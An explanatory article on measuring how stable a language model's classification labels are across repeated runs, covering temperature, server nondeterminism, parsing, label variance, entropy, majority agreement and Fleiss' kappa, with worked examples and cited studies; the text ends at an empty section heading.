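# Measuring how stable a language model's classifications are across repeated runs

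## Repeated runs and why labels change between them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers and companies use LLMs as classifiers by giving them a text, such as a customer review, a court judgment or an interview answer, and asking which label from a list fits it. A conventional classifier with fixed parameters gives the same text the same label every time, but an LLM given the same message and instructions may answer "complaint" on one run and "question" on another.

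Anyone who acts on a single label from a model, or publishes counts of such labels, can check their stability by asking again and seeing how often the label changes. An *item* is one text or question to classify. A *run* is one complete pass over the items with the same model, prompt and settings, and it yields one label per item. After ten runs each item has ten labels, and the share of the ten that went to each label is the item's *label distribution*. The term also refers to the probabilities that those shares estimate, which are the model's probabilities of producing each label under these settings. Rewording the prompt can change labels too, but a run with a new prompt belongs to a different experiment.

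### From scores to a label

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a setting called temperature, T, the formula (here as in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025)) is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

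where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Finally a parser, usually a few lines of ordinary code, reads a label out of the finished text. In the simplest case there is hardly anything to parse. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which covers repeated trials on multiple-choice tests, uses answers of a single letter, so a glance settles whether two runs agree.

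Suppose a prompt allows only the answers A and B, and the score of A is higher by 1. At temperature 1, A is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as B, a split of 73% to 27%. At temperature 0.2, dividing the scores by the temperature increases the difference from 1 to 5, so A is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable, a split of 99.3% to 0.7%. Over ten independent runs, the chance that all ten labels agree is about 4% at the higher temperature and about 94% at the lower one, even though the model's scores are identical. A stability figure therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it, because it depends on the settings as well as the model.

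The arithmetic is this simple only when the model writes the label first. Many current models write a chain of reasoning before the label, and each token of that reasoning is also sampled. The probability of label A is then the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in A. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so repeated runs are the practical way to estimate the label distribution.

Providers are restricting or discouraging the obvious remedy for unstable labels, which is to lower the temperature. According to the tutorial site Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that sampling settings are also restricted on those two models. Users cannot switch off reasoning in them either, because the models determine when and how much to reason. Google's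 *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. According to a table compiled by users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none".

A setting that a model ignores can mislead researchers more easily than one it rejects. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature value but ignore it. A research script that sets the temperature to 0 still runs on these models, so its author may report a setting that never applied.

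When users cannot set a model's temperature, they can still repeat the task to see how much the results vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) did this with GPT-5, whose temperature is not adjustable, running the same task three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

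### Why labels change even at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the same text then produces the same scores and therefore the same label. But Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish the randomness that designers deliberately add to sampling from a second kind that comes from the computing system and remains at temperature 0.

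The second kind starts with how computers add. They store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Horace He gave an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. He also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

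The order of additions can change between two identical requests because of other people's requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for small and large batches. The number of requests in the batch depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same text twice may therefore get slightly different scores, and if the two leading tokens were nearly tied, their ranking can flip. The rest of the text can then differ too. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. He rejects this explanation for language models, because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives a result that is identical to the last bit.

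He tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. He sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and it wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He then replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

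The replacement routines removed every difference, which is strong evidence for the cause in this setting. But the test used only one prompt on one model, and the output was a biography, which is much longer than a label. An answer of fewer than a hundred tokens would have been the same all 1,000 times. Length seems to matter for classification too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0, and found that agreement between runs fell as the answers got longer. They also ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, and it became deterministic, which fits He's account.

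Two identical requests can be processed in batches of different sizes, and a provider may also send them to different GPUs, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes. In that paper's two-week record of GPT-4.1's responses to the one-letter prompt "x", the model's token probabilities drift. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured shifts in token probabilities by running the same prompt alongside changing sets of other prompts. The shifts were much larger for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 than for those near 0 or 1.

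Researchers disagree about whether to remove this variation. Removing it slows the software down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the new routines and 42 seconds after some tuning. Thinking Machines Lab considers the variation a bug worth fixing despite the slowdown. Joshi and colleagues reply that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that forcing it to give a single answer hides the distribution. They care more about keeping the distribution the same from day to day than about keeping each output the same. Their objection is a good one for classification. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.500 and another 0.499, deterministic software will return the first label in all ten runs, and the results won't show how close the second label came.

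### Raw text and parsed label

Two runs can differ in wording and still give the same label. Atil and colleagues counted agreement both ways: the share of questions on which all ten raw texts were identical, character by character, and the share on which all ten parsed answers were. The gap is often huge. These are their results for GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | All ten texts identical | All ten parsed answers identical |
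|---|---|---|
| Picking the humorous edit of a band or film title | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

In the first task, nearly all the variation was in phrasing. In college mathematics, half the questions received at least two different answers. The models are old, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between a change in wording and a change in answer applies to any model. More recently, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reported differences in exact text in only 1% to 7% of cases, and over 99% agreement once a second language model had matched equivalent answers. Part of the contrast is probably due to how stability was measured, since one differing character in ten runs is enough to fail the strict test of Atil and colleagues.

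Label stability is measured on the parsed answer, so the parser is part of the measurement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a typical parser, used for yes-or-no answers from the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the response opens with "yes" or "no", the parser takes that word as the label, which was enough for 67% of trials. Otherwise it looks for either word near the start of the first three sentences, and if it finds neither, it looks for phrases such as "I agree" or "I don't think so". A check of 100 responses that needed these later steps found two kinds of error. The parser could count negations such as "absolutely not" as agreement, which happened in about 0.2% of trials until the researchers added a rule to prevent it. In about 2% of the cases that went to phrase matching, the response opened with one view and argued for the other, which no parser can resolve.

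Errors like these can make labels change between runs even when the model's answer does not. Without the extra rule, one run that answers "no" and another that answers "absolutely not" would receive opposite labels. Keeping the raw text of every run is useful because a better parser can be applied to it later. Comparing agreement on labels with agreement on texts is a simple check for errors. Identical texts must yield identical labels, so agreement on labels can never be lower. One result from Atil and colleagues fails this check. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the band-and-film-title task, without worked examples, they list 97.2% agreement on texts and 95.6% on answers, so either the parsing or the table contains an error. They caution that their parser has many hard-coded parts.

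Some outputs contain no permitted label. The model may refuse, run out of space before giving a label, or answer "none of the above" when the prompt doesn't offer that choice. Dropping these outputs distorts the result. If an item gets label A in six runs and a refusal in four, dropping the refusals makes it look perfectly stable, even though a user would have received no label in four runs out of ten. Retrying until a valid label appears has the same effect and is harder to detect afterwards. Invalid outputs should count as a separate label in the label distribution and as wrong answers when computing accuracy. An item on which all ten runs refuse then counts as stable, which is correct but easily misread, so the share of invalid outputs should be reported beside any stability figure.

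Automatic fallbacks should be checked for the same reason. Anthropic marks a refusal by Claude Fable 5.1 with an explicit code and offers an option to send the refused request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. This is useful in a product, but in a stability measurement it mixes the labels of two models within one run, so the option should stay off.

### Repeated runs and retraining

An older line of research on stability uses "run" differently, to mean a round of training. Smaller models usually need fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, before they can classify. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made during this training. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times per task, with a different seed each time, and compared the resulting models in pairs. On a sentiment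 task, two models gave the same label to 98.1% of items on average. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed on only 71.84%, with an average accuracy of 69.6%.

Those figures describe a training procedure. Each seed produced a model with different weights, and each of the five models could still give the same label to the same text every time. Repeated runs use the same weights, and only the sampled tokens and the state of the server vary, so neither measure can substitute for the other. With commercial models, runs made weeks apart may compare two different models, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. It is safer to do all the runs within a short time and record any version identifier the provider returns.

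### Five items, ten runs each

An invented data set illustrates the measures. In it, one model classified each of five items ten times as A, B or C, with no invalid outputs. An item's *majority label* is its most frequent label across the runs, even if it occurs in fewer than half of them.

| Item | Runs with A | Runs with B | Runs with C | Majority label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A | A |
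| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A | B |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | A | B |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A | A |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A | A |

The model gives items 1 and 2 the same label in all ten runs, but their true labels differ, so it is right every time on one and wrong every time on the other. Its labels for item 3 are fairly stable but mostly wrong. Items 4 and 5 each get label A in six runs and differ only in the labels they get in the other four.

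Four measures quantify the variation in such rows. Label variance is the chance that two independent runs on the same item give different labels. Label entropy is zero when every run agrees and grows as the runs spread more evenly over more labels. Agreement with the majority label is the share of runs that gave the most frequent label. The margin is how much more often the most frequent label appears than the second most frequent, and a related version compares the probabilities the model assigns to its two most likely labels in a single run.

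## Label variance and entropy over labels

### Label variance

Item 4 in the table received label A in six runs and label B in four. Suppose someone draws one label at random from this label distribution and then, independently, a second. Both are A with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both are B with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the two labels agree 52% of the time and differ 48% of the time. The second figure, 0.48, is the item's *label variance*. If pⱼ is the share of runs that gave label j, the general formula is

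V = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

The sum is the chance that two independent runs agree, and V is the chance that they don't. The five items have label variances of 0, 0, 0.32, 0.48 and 0.56, which average 0.272, so about 27% of the labels should differ between two runs of the whole classification.

The name "variance" comes from a second derivation. Labels are not numbers, but one can write each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in its own position: A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). Position j then holds a 1 in a share pⱼ of the runs and a 0 in the rest, and the ordinary variance of such a number is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Adding up the positions gives

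Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = Σⱼ pⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ² = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

because the shares add up to 1. For item 5 the three positions contribute 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16, which makes 0.56.

With two labels, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of either one. This is twice the variance of a yes-or-no variable, because each label contributes p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. With C labels the maximum is 1 − 1/C, or 0.667 for three labels, so raw values from tasks with different numbers of labels are not comparable.

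V has several names. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) call it Gini impurity in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call it IID mismatch in *Same Question, Different Answers* and compute it over paraphrases of a question instead of repeated runs. Other definitions of variance for categories give different numbers. Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert defined variance as half of V when they split classifier error into bias and variance in 1996. Pedro Domingos used one minus the majority share in a similar decomposition in 2000. Item 4 has a variance of 0.48, 0.24 or 0.40 depending on the definition, so a paper that reports a "variance" of labels needs to give its formula.

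Another version of label variance uses only pairs of distinct runs. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a model translates each software requirement into a logical formula five times, and the consistency score is the share of the ten pairs of runs that agree. One minus that score is the pairwise counterpart of label variance. For item 4, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives 0.533 instead of 0.48. The squared shares give the lower figure because they also count each run as agreeing with itself. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows.

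### Numeric codes and ordered labels

Data files often store labels as numbers, but when the categories have no natural order, such as "complaint", "question" and "praise", any numbering is arbitrary and so is the resulting variance. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, item 4 has a variance of 0.24 and item 5 has 0.64, so item 5 looks much less stable. If B is 3 and C is 2 instead, the same runs give variances of 0.96 for item 4 and 0.64 for item 5, so item 4 looks less stable.

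Some categories have an order, which label variance ignores. Suppose a model labels one review "negative" five times and "neutral" five times, and another "negative" five times and "positive" five times. Both reviews have a label variance of 0.5, though the second pair of labels is further apart. A measure for ordered labels should depend on that distance. Scoring negative, neutral and positive as 0, 1 and 2 gives an ordinary variance of 0.25 for the first review and 1 for the second.

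Ordinary variance equals half the average squared distance between two independent runs. If every pair of different labels is at distance 1, the average squared distance is V, the chance that two runs disagree, and half of it is Kohavi and Wolpert's version. Choosing between ordinary variance and label variance therefore means deciding whether some disagreements are worse than others. Using numeric scores also assumes that the step from negative to neutral is as large as the step from neutral to positive, which may not be true.

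A cruder option is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), language models rated the quality of classification schemes for software engineering on a scale from 1 to 5, five times each. The average range was roughly a quarter of a point for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and about half a point for DeepSeek-V3.2. The range is easy to understand, but it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Extra runs can widen it but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

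### Label entropy

Label entropy comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In Shannon's theory an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise: 1 bit if the probability is one half, 2 bits if it is a quarter and 3.3 bits if it is a tenth. Label entropy is the average surprise over an item's label distribution:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Labels that never occur add nothing to the entropy. For item 4, label A occurs in 60% of the runs and has 0.737 bits of information, while label B occurs in 40% and has 1.322 bits, so the entropy, which is their weighted average, is 0.971 bits.

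| Item | Runs with A, B, C | Label variance | Label entropy (bits) | Entropy divided by log₂ 3 | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.32 | 0.722 | 0.455 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 6, 4, 0 | 0.48 | 0.971 | 0.613 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.56 | 1.371 | 0.865 | 2.59 |

The last column is 2 to the power of the entropy. It gives the number of equally frequent labels that would have the same entropy, and many readers will find it easier to picture than bits.

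The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Many papers and software libraries use the natural logarithm, which gives nats. One bit is 0.693 nats. An entropy of 0.6 is ambiguous without its unit, because 0.6 nats corresponds to about 1.8 effective labels and 0.6 bits to about 1.5.

The maximum entropy, like the maximum label variance, depends on the number of labels. For human labels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports entropies of up to 1.58 bits on tasks with three labels and up to 1.00 bit on a task with two. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses one minus this normalised entropy to measure how concentrated a model's label probabilities are.

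*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) normalises votes by several models differently, dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of voters. Applied to the ten runs of item 5, this gives 0.41, while dividing by the logarithm of the number of labels gives 0.87. The number of runs matters because three runs can yield at most three different labels, so on a task with twenty labels their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 3, however unstable the model is. It is therefore safer to divide by the logarithm of whichever is smaller, the number of labels or the number of runs. Treating invalid outputs as a label also affects the result. On a three-label task, it raises the number of labels to four, which lowers the normalised entropy of item 5 from 0.87 to 0.69 even though all its runs were valid.

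Label variance and label entropy differ most in how they weight rare labels. With two labels, entropy in bits is 2 times the label variance at an even split, 2.6 times when the rarer label has a 10% share, and 4.1 times when it has a 1% share. The ratio grows because a label's surprise, the negative logarithm of its share, keeps growing as the label gets rarer. Entropy also rises more when the minority runs split across several labels. From item 4 to item 5, four B runs become two B and two C, which raises label variance by 17% and entropy by 41%.

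Entropy gives rare labels more weight than label variance does, which is useful if an occasional odd label could do harm, as in screening for emergencies. The extra weight also makes entropy more sensitive to stray labels from parser errors and harder to estimate from few runs, which often miss rare labels. Label variance is easier to interpret because it converts directly to the share of labels that a second run would change.

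### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

Papers about language models also report other entropies, which can be high when label entropy is low, or the reverse. The most common is next-token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's token probabilities at each step, averaged over the response, as in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026). Commercial providers usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so that paper first rescales them to add up to 1.

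Token entropy mostly reflects choices of wording. If a model's explanations vary widely in wording across runs but always lead to label A, its token entropy is high and its label entropy is zero. Conversely, suppose a response has 200 tokens, and every token but one is fully determined by the text before it. At the remaining position, two words that lead to different labels each have probability 0.5. The average token entropy is 1/200 = 0.005 bits, but the label entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels.

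When a model reasons before it answers, the label token's probabilities in a single run can understate how much the label varies across runs. If half of the model's chains of reasoning end with a 99% probability of A and the other half with a 99% probability of B, the label token has an entropy of only 0.08 bits in any single run. Across runs, however, the two labels are equally common, so the label entropy is 1 bit. The difference comes from variation in the reasoning, and a single run contains only one sample of that reasoning.

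Repeated labels lose information too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which compares ways of predicting when language models make mistakes as judges, notes that items with the same split of votes have the same vote entropy even when the models' probabilities differ. If the label is the first token and the provider reveals its probability, that probability can distinguish items that get the same votes in a handful of runs.

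Semantic entropy is meant for free-text answers, where no list of labels exists. It groups the answers by meaning and then takes the entropy over the groups. Counting distinct texts would overstate the instability, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are different texts with the same meaning. In classification, the parser groups the answers by fixed rules, so label entropy is the special case in which the groups are known in advance. Like a parser, the software that decides which answers mean the same can make mistakes. In *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025), a model answers each of 200 questions ten times at temperature 1. Software then converts the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are generally close together for answers with similar meanings, before estimating the Shannon entropy.

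### Studies of label entropy across runs

*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2025) makes the most detailed use of label entropy in text classification. The study used short notes in which Boston police officers describe encounters with the public. Language models labelled each note positive, inconclusive or negative, separately for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The researchers tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each with two prompts. One quoted the codebook written for human coders, and the other was a custom prompt refined by trial and error. They also tested GPT-4o with the codebook prompt. Each of the five combinations of model and prompt labelled every note ten times. For comparison, two people without special expertise coded 500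 of the notes, and the researchers settled the coders' disagreements.

In all five combinations, average entropy was lower on notes where the model's majority label matched the human label than on notes where it didn't. This also held within each label (positive, negative and inconclusive), so the large number of easy negatives does not fully explain the result. The difference was greater for larger models and for the custom prompts. This makes entropy a plausible way to choose which notes a person should check.

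Notes labeled inconclusive had the highest entropy, partly because of the method. The researchers recorded a note as inconclusive when no label had a majority among the ten runs, which, as they acknowledge, moved some of the least stable notes into that category. The three labels also have an order, and when comparing models with people, the researchers scored them 0, 1 and 2 so that large mismatches counted for more. Their entropy figures ignore this order, so a note that alternates between negative and positive can have the same entropy as one that alternates between negative and inconclusive.

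The prompt strongly affected stability. In a larger sample of 4,000 notes, the smaller Llama model gave a unanimous "negative" for alcohol dependence on 12% of notes with the codebook prompt and on 91% with the custom prompt. Zero entropy, where all runs give the same label, was also a better sign of agreement with the human label for some labels than for others. When GPT-4o answered "negative" in all ten runs, it matched the human label in at least 98.9% of cases for each of the four vulnerabilities. Its inconclusive labels rarely matched more than 70% to 80% of the time, even when all ten runs agreed.

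These models are now old. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applies repeated labelling to UK police logs, with five runs at temperature 0.7.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, measured entropy over only three runs. They gave models 534 code files in which human reviewers had found a security defect. Human raters sorted each response into one of four categories by how well it identified the defect. With three runs, a file's entropy can take only three values: 0 if all the responses fall in the same category, 0.918 bits if one differs, and 1.585 bits if all three differ. Average entropy ranged from 0.016 to 0.942 bits. The lowest average corresponds to one response differing on about two files out of 118. The highest is above 0.918, so some files must have received responses in three different categories.

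GPT-4, used through its API with a prompt that asked it to work in steps, had the lowest average entropy. The raters judged 98.6% of its responses on those files "misleading", a category that includes failing to find any defect. Yu and colleagues suggest that it was consistent because it tended to find nothing. DeepSeek-R1, the best performer in the study, had averages between 0.51 and 0.57 on the Python files. It is a reasoning model from 2025 (the other models date from 2023 and 2024). Low entropy may help to pick out the items on which one model is reliable, as in the Boston study, but it is a poor way to choose between models. The entropies also describe the quality of the responses, not their content, so two runs that miss the real defect and report different imaginary ones can still count as identical.

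In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature 0.2 on mathematics problems and on a task of predicting the emoji in a tweet. Entropy was close to zero on the mathematics problems. On the emoji task, over half of the queries received inconsistent answers, and the entropies were spread widely, with several peaks. The researchers attribute the difference to the emoji task being subjective. That may be right, but the task also has twenty possible labels, including several hearts, and near-synonymous labels would produce high entropy even if the model interpreted the tweet the same way each time. The peaks arise at least partly because five runs can produce only seven different entropy values.

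Nakamura and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and calculated both label variance and entropy. They calculated each label's share across 13 models instead of across repeated runs. The models and three human coders answered a yes-or-no question about each of 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the studies where the coders agreed more, average label variance was 0.075 on texts that all three coders labelled the same way and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. Average entropy was 0.178 and 0.551 bits, respectively. Both measures were roughly three times as high on the texts where the coders disagreed, so the choice between them made little difference to the conclusion.

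They also ran seven open models ten times on each text at temperature 1, but recorded only whether the label ever changed. For GPT-OSS-20B, it changed on 41% of the texts that human coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. For four of the seven models, the difference between the two groups of texts was not significant. This yes-or-no score treats a text with one differing label out of ten the same as a text that splits five to five, although their entropies are 0.47 and 1 bit. Label variance or entropy, calculated from the same ten labels, might have revealed differences that the simpler score could not.

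## Agreement with the majority label

Agreement is easier to explain than variance or entropy because it only involves counting. An item's *majority share* is the share of its runs that gave the majority label. The five items have majority shares of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.80, so 80% of all labels match their item's majority label. The *unanimity rate* is the share of items on which every run gave the same label. Only items 1 and 2 are unanimous, so the rate is 40%.

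The majority share does not depend on how the remaining labels are distributed, so it is the same for items 4 and 5. The unanimity rate does not distinguish slightly unstable items from very unstable ones.

Two labels can tie for first place. If five runs return A and five return B, the majority share is 0.5 either way, but the majority label depends on how the researcher breaks the tie. A sound rule is to choose at random between the tied labels and record the seed. Breaking ties alphabetically is easier to reproduce but always favours the same label, which can bias counts. An odd number of runs prevents ties only if there are two labels and no invalid outputs.

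### Unanimity falls with more runs

Suppose a model gives an item label A with probability 0.9 and label B with probability 0.1 on every run. All the labels agree 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time with three runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The rate falls even though the item is equally stable in each case, because every extra run gives the less likely label another chance to appear. Unanimity rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

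No formula converts one rate into the other, because the conversion depends on how the instability is spread over the items. If every item is like the one above, the unanimity rate falls from 73% at three runs to 35% at ten. A collection in which 64% of items never change and 36% split evenly also has a unanimity rate of 73% at three runs, but its rate at ten runs is 64%.

Anyone with the labels from ten runs can calculate the rate for three by checking every set of three runs. For the five items in the table, the rate is 57% for three runs and 40% for all ten. The majority share also depends on the number of runs, though less strongly. An evenly split item has an average majority share of 0.75 over three runs, because one of the two labels must appear at least twice, and 0.62 over ten.

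Pairwise agreement, the chance that two different runs agree, avoids the problem. For the item with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 82% on average, however many runs there are. With only two runs, it equals the unanimity rate. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) counts matching labels for about 15,000 child welfare records that the model classified twice because they happened to appear in two separate data extractions.

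### Chance agreement and rare labels

Runs can agree for an uninteresting reason. If a model answers "no" to almost everything, two runs will agree on almost everything, even if the few "yes" labels fall on different items each time. Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement that would occur if each run scattered its labels over the items at random. For several runs, the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971:

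κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the pairwise agreement averaged over the items. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by pooling the labels from all items and runs and summing the squared share of each label. Kappa is 1 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is an older version for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is closely related to Fleiss' kappa but also handles missing labels and ordered categories.

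In the table of five items, 80% of all labels are A, 16% are B and 4% are C, so Pₑ = 0.64 + 0.0256 + 0.0016 = 0.667. The average pairwise agreement is 0.698, but kappa is only 0.09 because A is the majority label for every item. A random process that ignored the texts and answered A 80% of the time would agree with itself almost as often.

Kappa is also related to label variance. Rearranging the formula gives

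1 − κ = (1 − P) / (1 − Pₑ)

The numerator is the average variance of labels within an item, computed over pairs of labels, and the denominator is the variance of all labels pooled together. When one label dominates the data, the denominator is small, so a little instability within items lowers kappa a lot.

Suppose two runs each label 20 of 1,000 items positive, but only 10 items are positive in both. The runs disagree on 20 items and agree on the other 980, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49. If half of the labels in each run were positive, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

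Many researchers regard this as a defect of kappa. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) calls it the "high-agreement low-kappa paradox" and credits Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti with describing it. In that paper, five judges sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. On one set of 160 prompts, the consensus label was always "code" and average agreement was 85%, but kappa was uninformative. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.067. That paper also reports PABAK, a prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two labels, PABAK is 2P − 1, so it would be 0.96 in the example above. It is raw agreement on a different scale and contains no extra information about the rare label.

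Others find a low kappa useful. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models checked the same answers for several features. On one feature that all three rarely found, they agreed often, but the low kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers had it.

The choice of measure depends on what the labels are for. In the example with 1,000 items, both runs label 2% of items positive, which is enough for someone who only wants to know how common positives are. Someone who acts on the positives has a serious problem, because a second run would replace half of them. The kappa of 0.49 reflects this problem, which the 98% agreement hides. A simpler figure is the share of one run's positives that another run also labels positive, which is 50% here and needs no chance correction.

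Rare labels do not always produce a low kappa. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the frequency and kappa of each category for three judges who looked for faults in 249 failed pieces of work. The highest kappa, 0.880, is for a fault that the judges recorded in only 4.7% of judgments. Another fault, at 3.1%, has a kappa of 0.551, and the most common fault, at 68.1%, has 0.612. Because the paper reports the frequencies, a reader can calculate from kappa that the judges agreed about 97% of the time on the fault with a kappa of 0.551 and only about 83% of the time on the one with 0.612.

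Kappa is undefined when every run gives every item the same label, because the formula becomes 0/0. Fleiss' version also requires the same number of labels for every item, so a single missing label can leave it undefined. A missing label is probably why *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa for only 166 of its 168 combinations of model, task design and outcome. One response to a design that asked for both outcomes at once was unusable. The researchers ran seven models three times each on 3,000 tweets. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs.

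For most purposes, pairwise agreement is the best main figure, since it does not depend on the number of runs and equals one minus the label variance. The unanimity rate is also useful for showing how many items never changed, provided the number of runs appears beside it. If some labels are rare, researchers should also report how often each label occurs and how often a second run assigns it again. Kappa is worth including for comparison with other studies, but the verbal grades that often accompany it are not. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who proposed in 1977 that values above 0.80 be called "almost perfect", described their divisions as arbitrary.

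When one text can have several labels, agreement needs to be calculated separately for each label. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) did this for five runs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, treating each of 11 distorted patterns of thinking as its own yes-or-no question. The paper mainly reports averages over the 11 kappas, which can hide an unstable rare label among stable common ones, but its appendix lists each kappa.

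### Whether the majority label is repeatable

Researchers often run a model several times and keep only the majority label. They expect the vote to be more stable than a single run, and may also hope it is more accurate. The gain in stability depends on the item. If the model gives label A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a five-run vote goes to A about 68% of the time. Two separate votes therefore agree with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 57%, compared with 52% for two single runs. Using five times as many runs raises agreement by about five percentage points in this case.

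| Probabilities of the two labels | Two single runs agree | Two five-run votes agree | Two 25-run votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 57% | 74% |
| 80% and 20% | 68% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Voting works well for items that were already fairly stable and does little for the others. No number of runs helps with an evenly split item, because it has no majority label. A data set of majority labels can therefore look reliable even when some of its labels are close to random. Publishing the vote counts with the labels lets readers identify those items. Taking a second vote on a new set of runs would directly measure how repeatable the majority labels are.

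### Studies of agreement across runs

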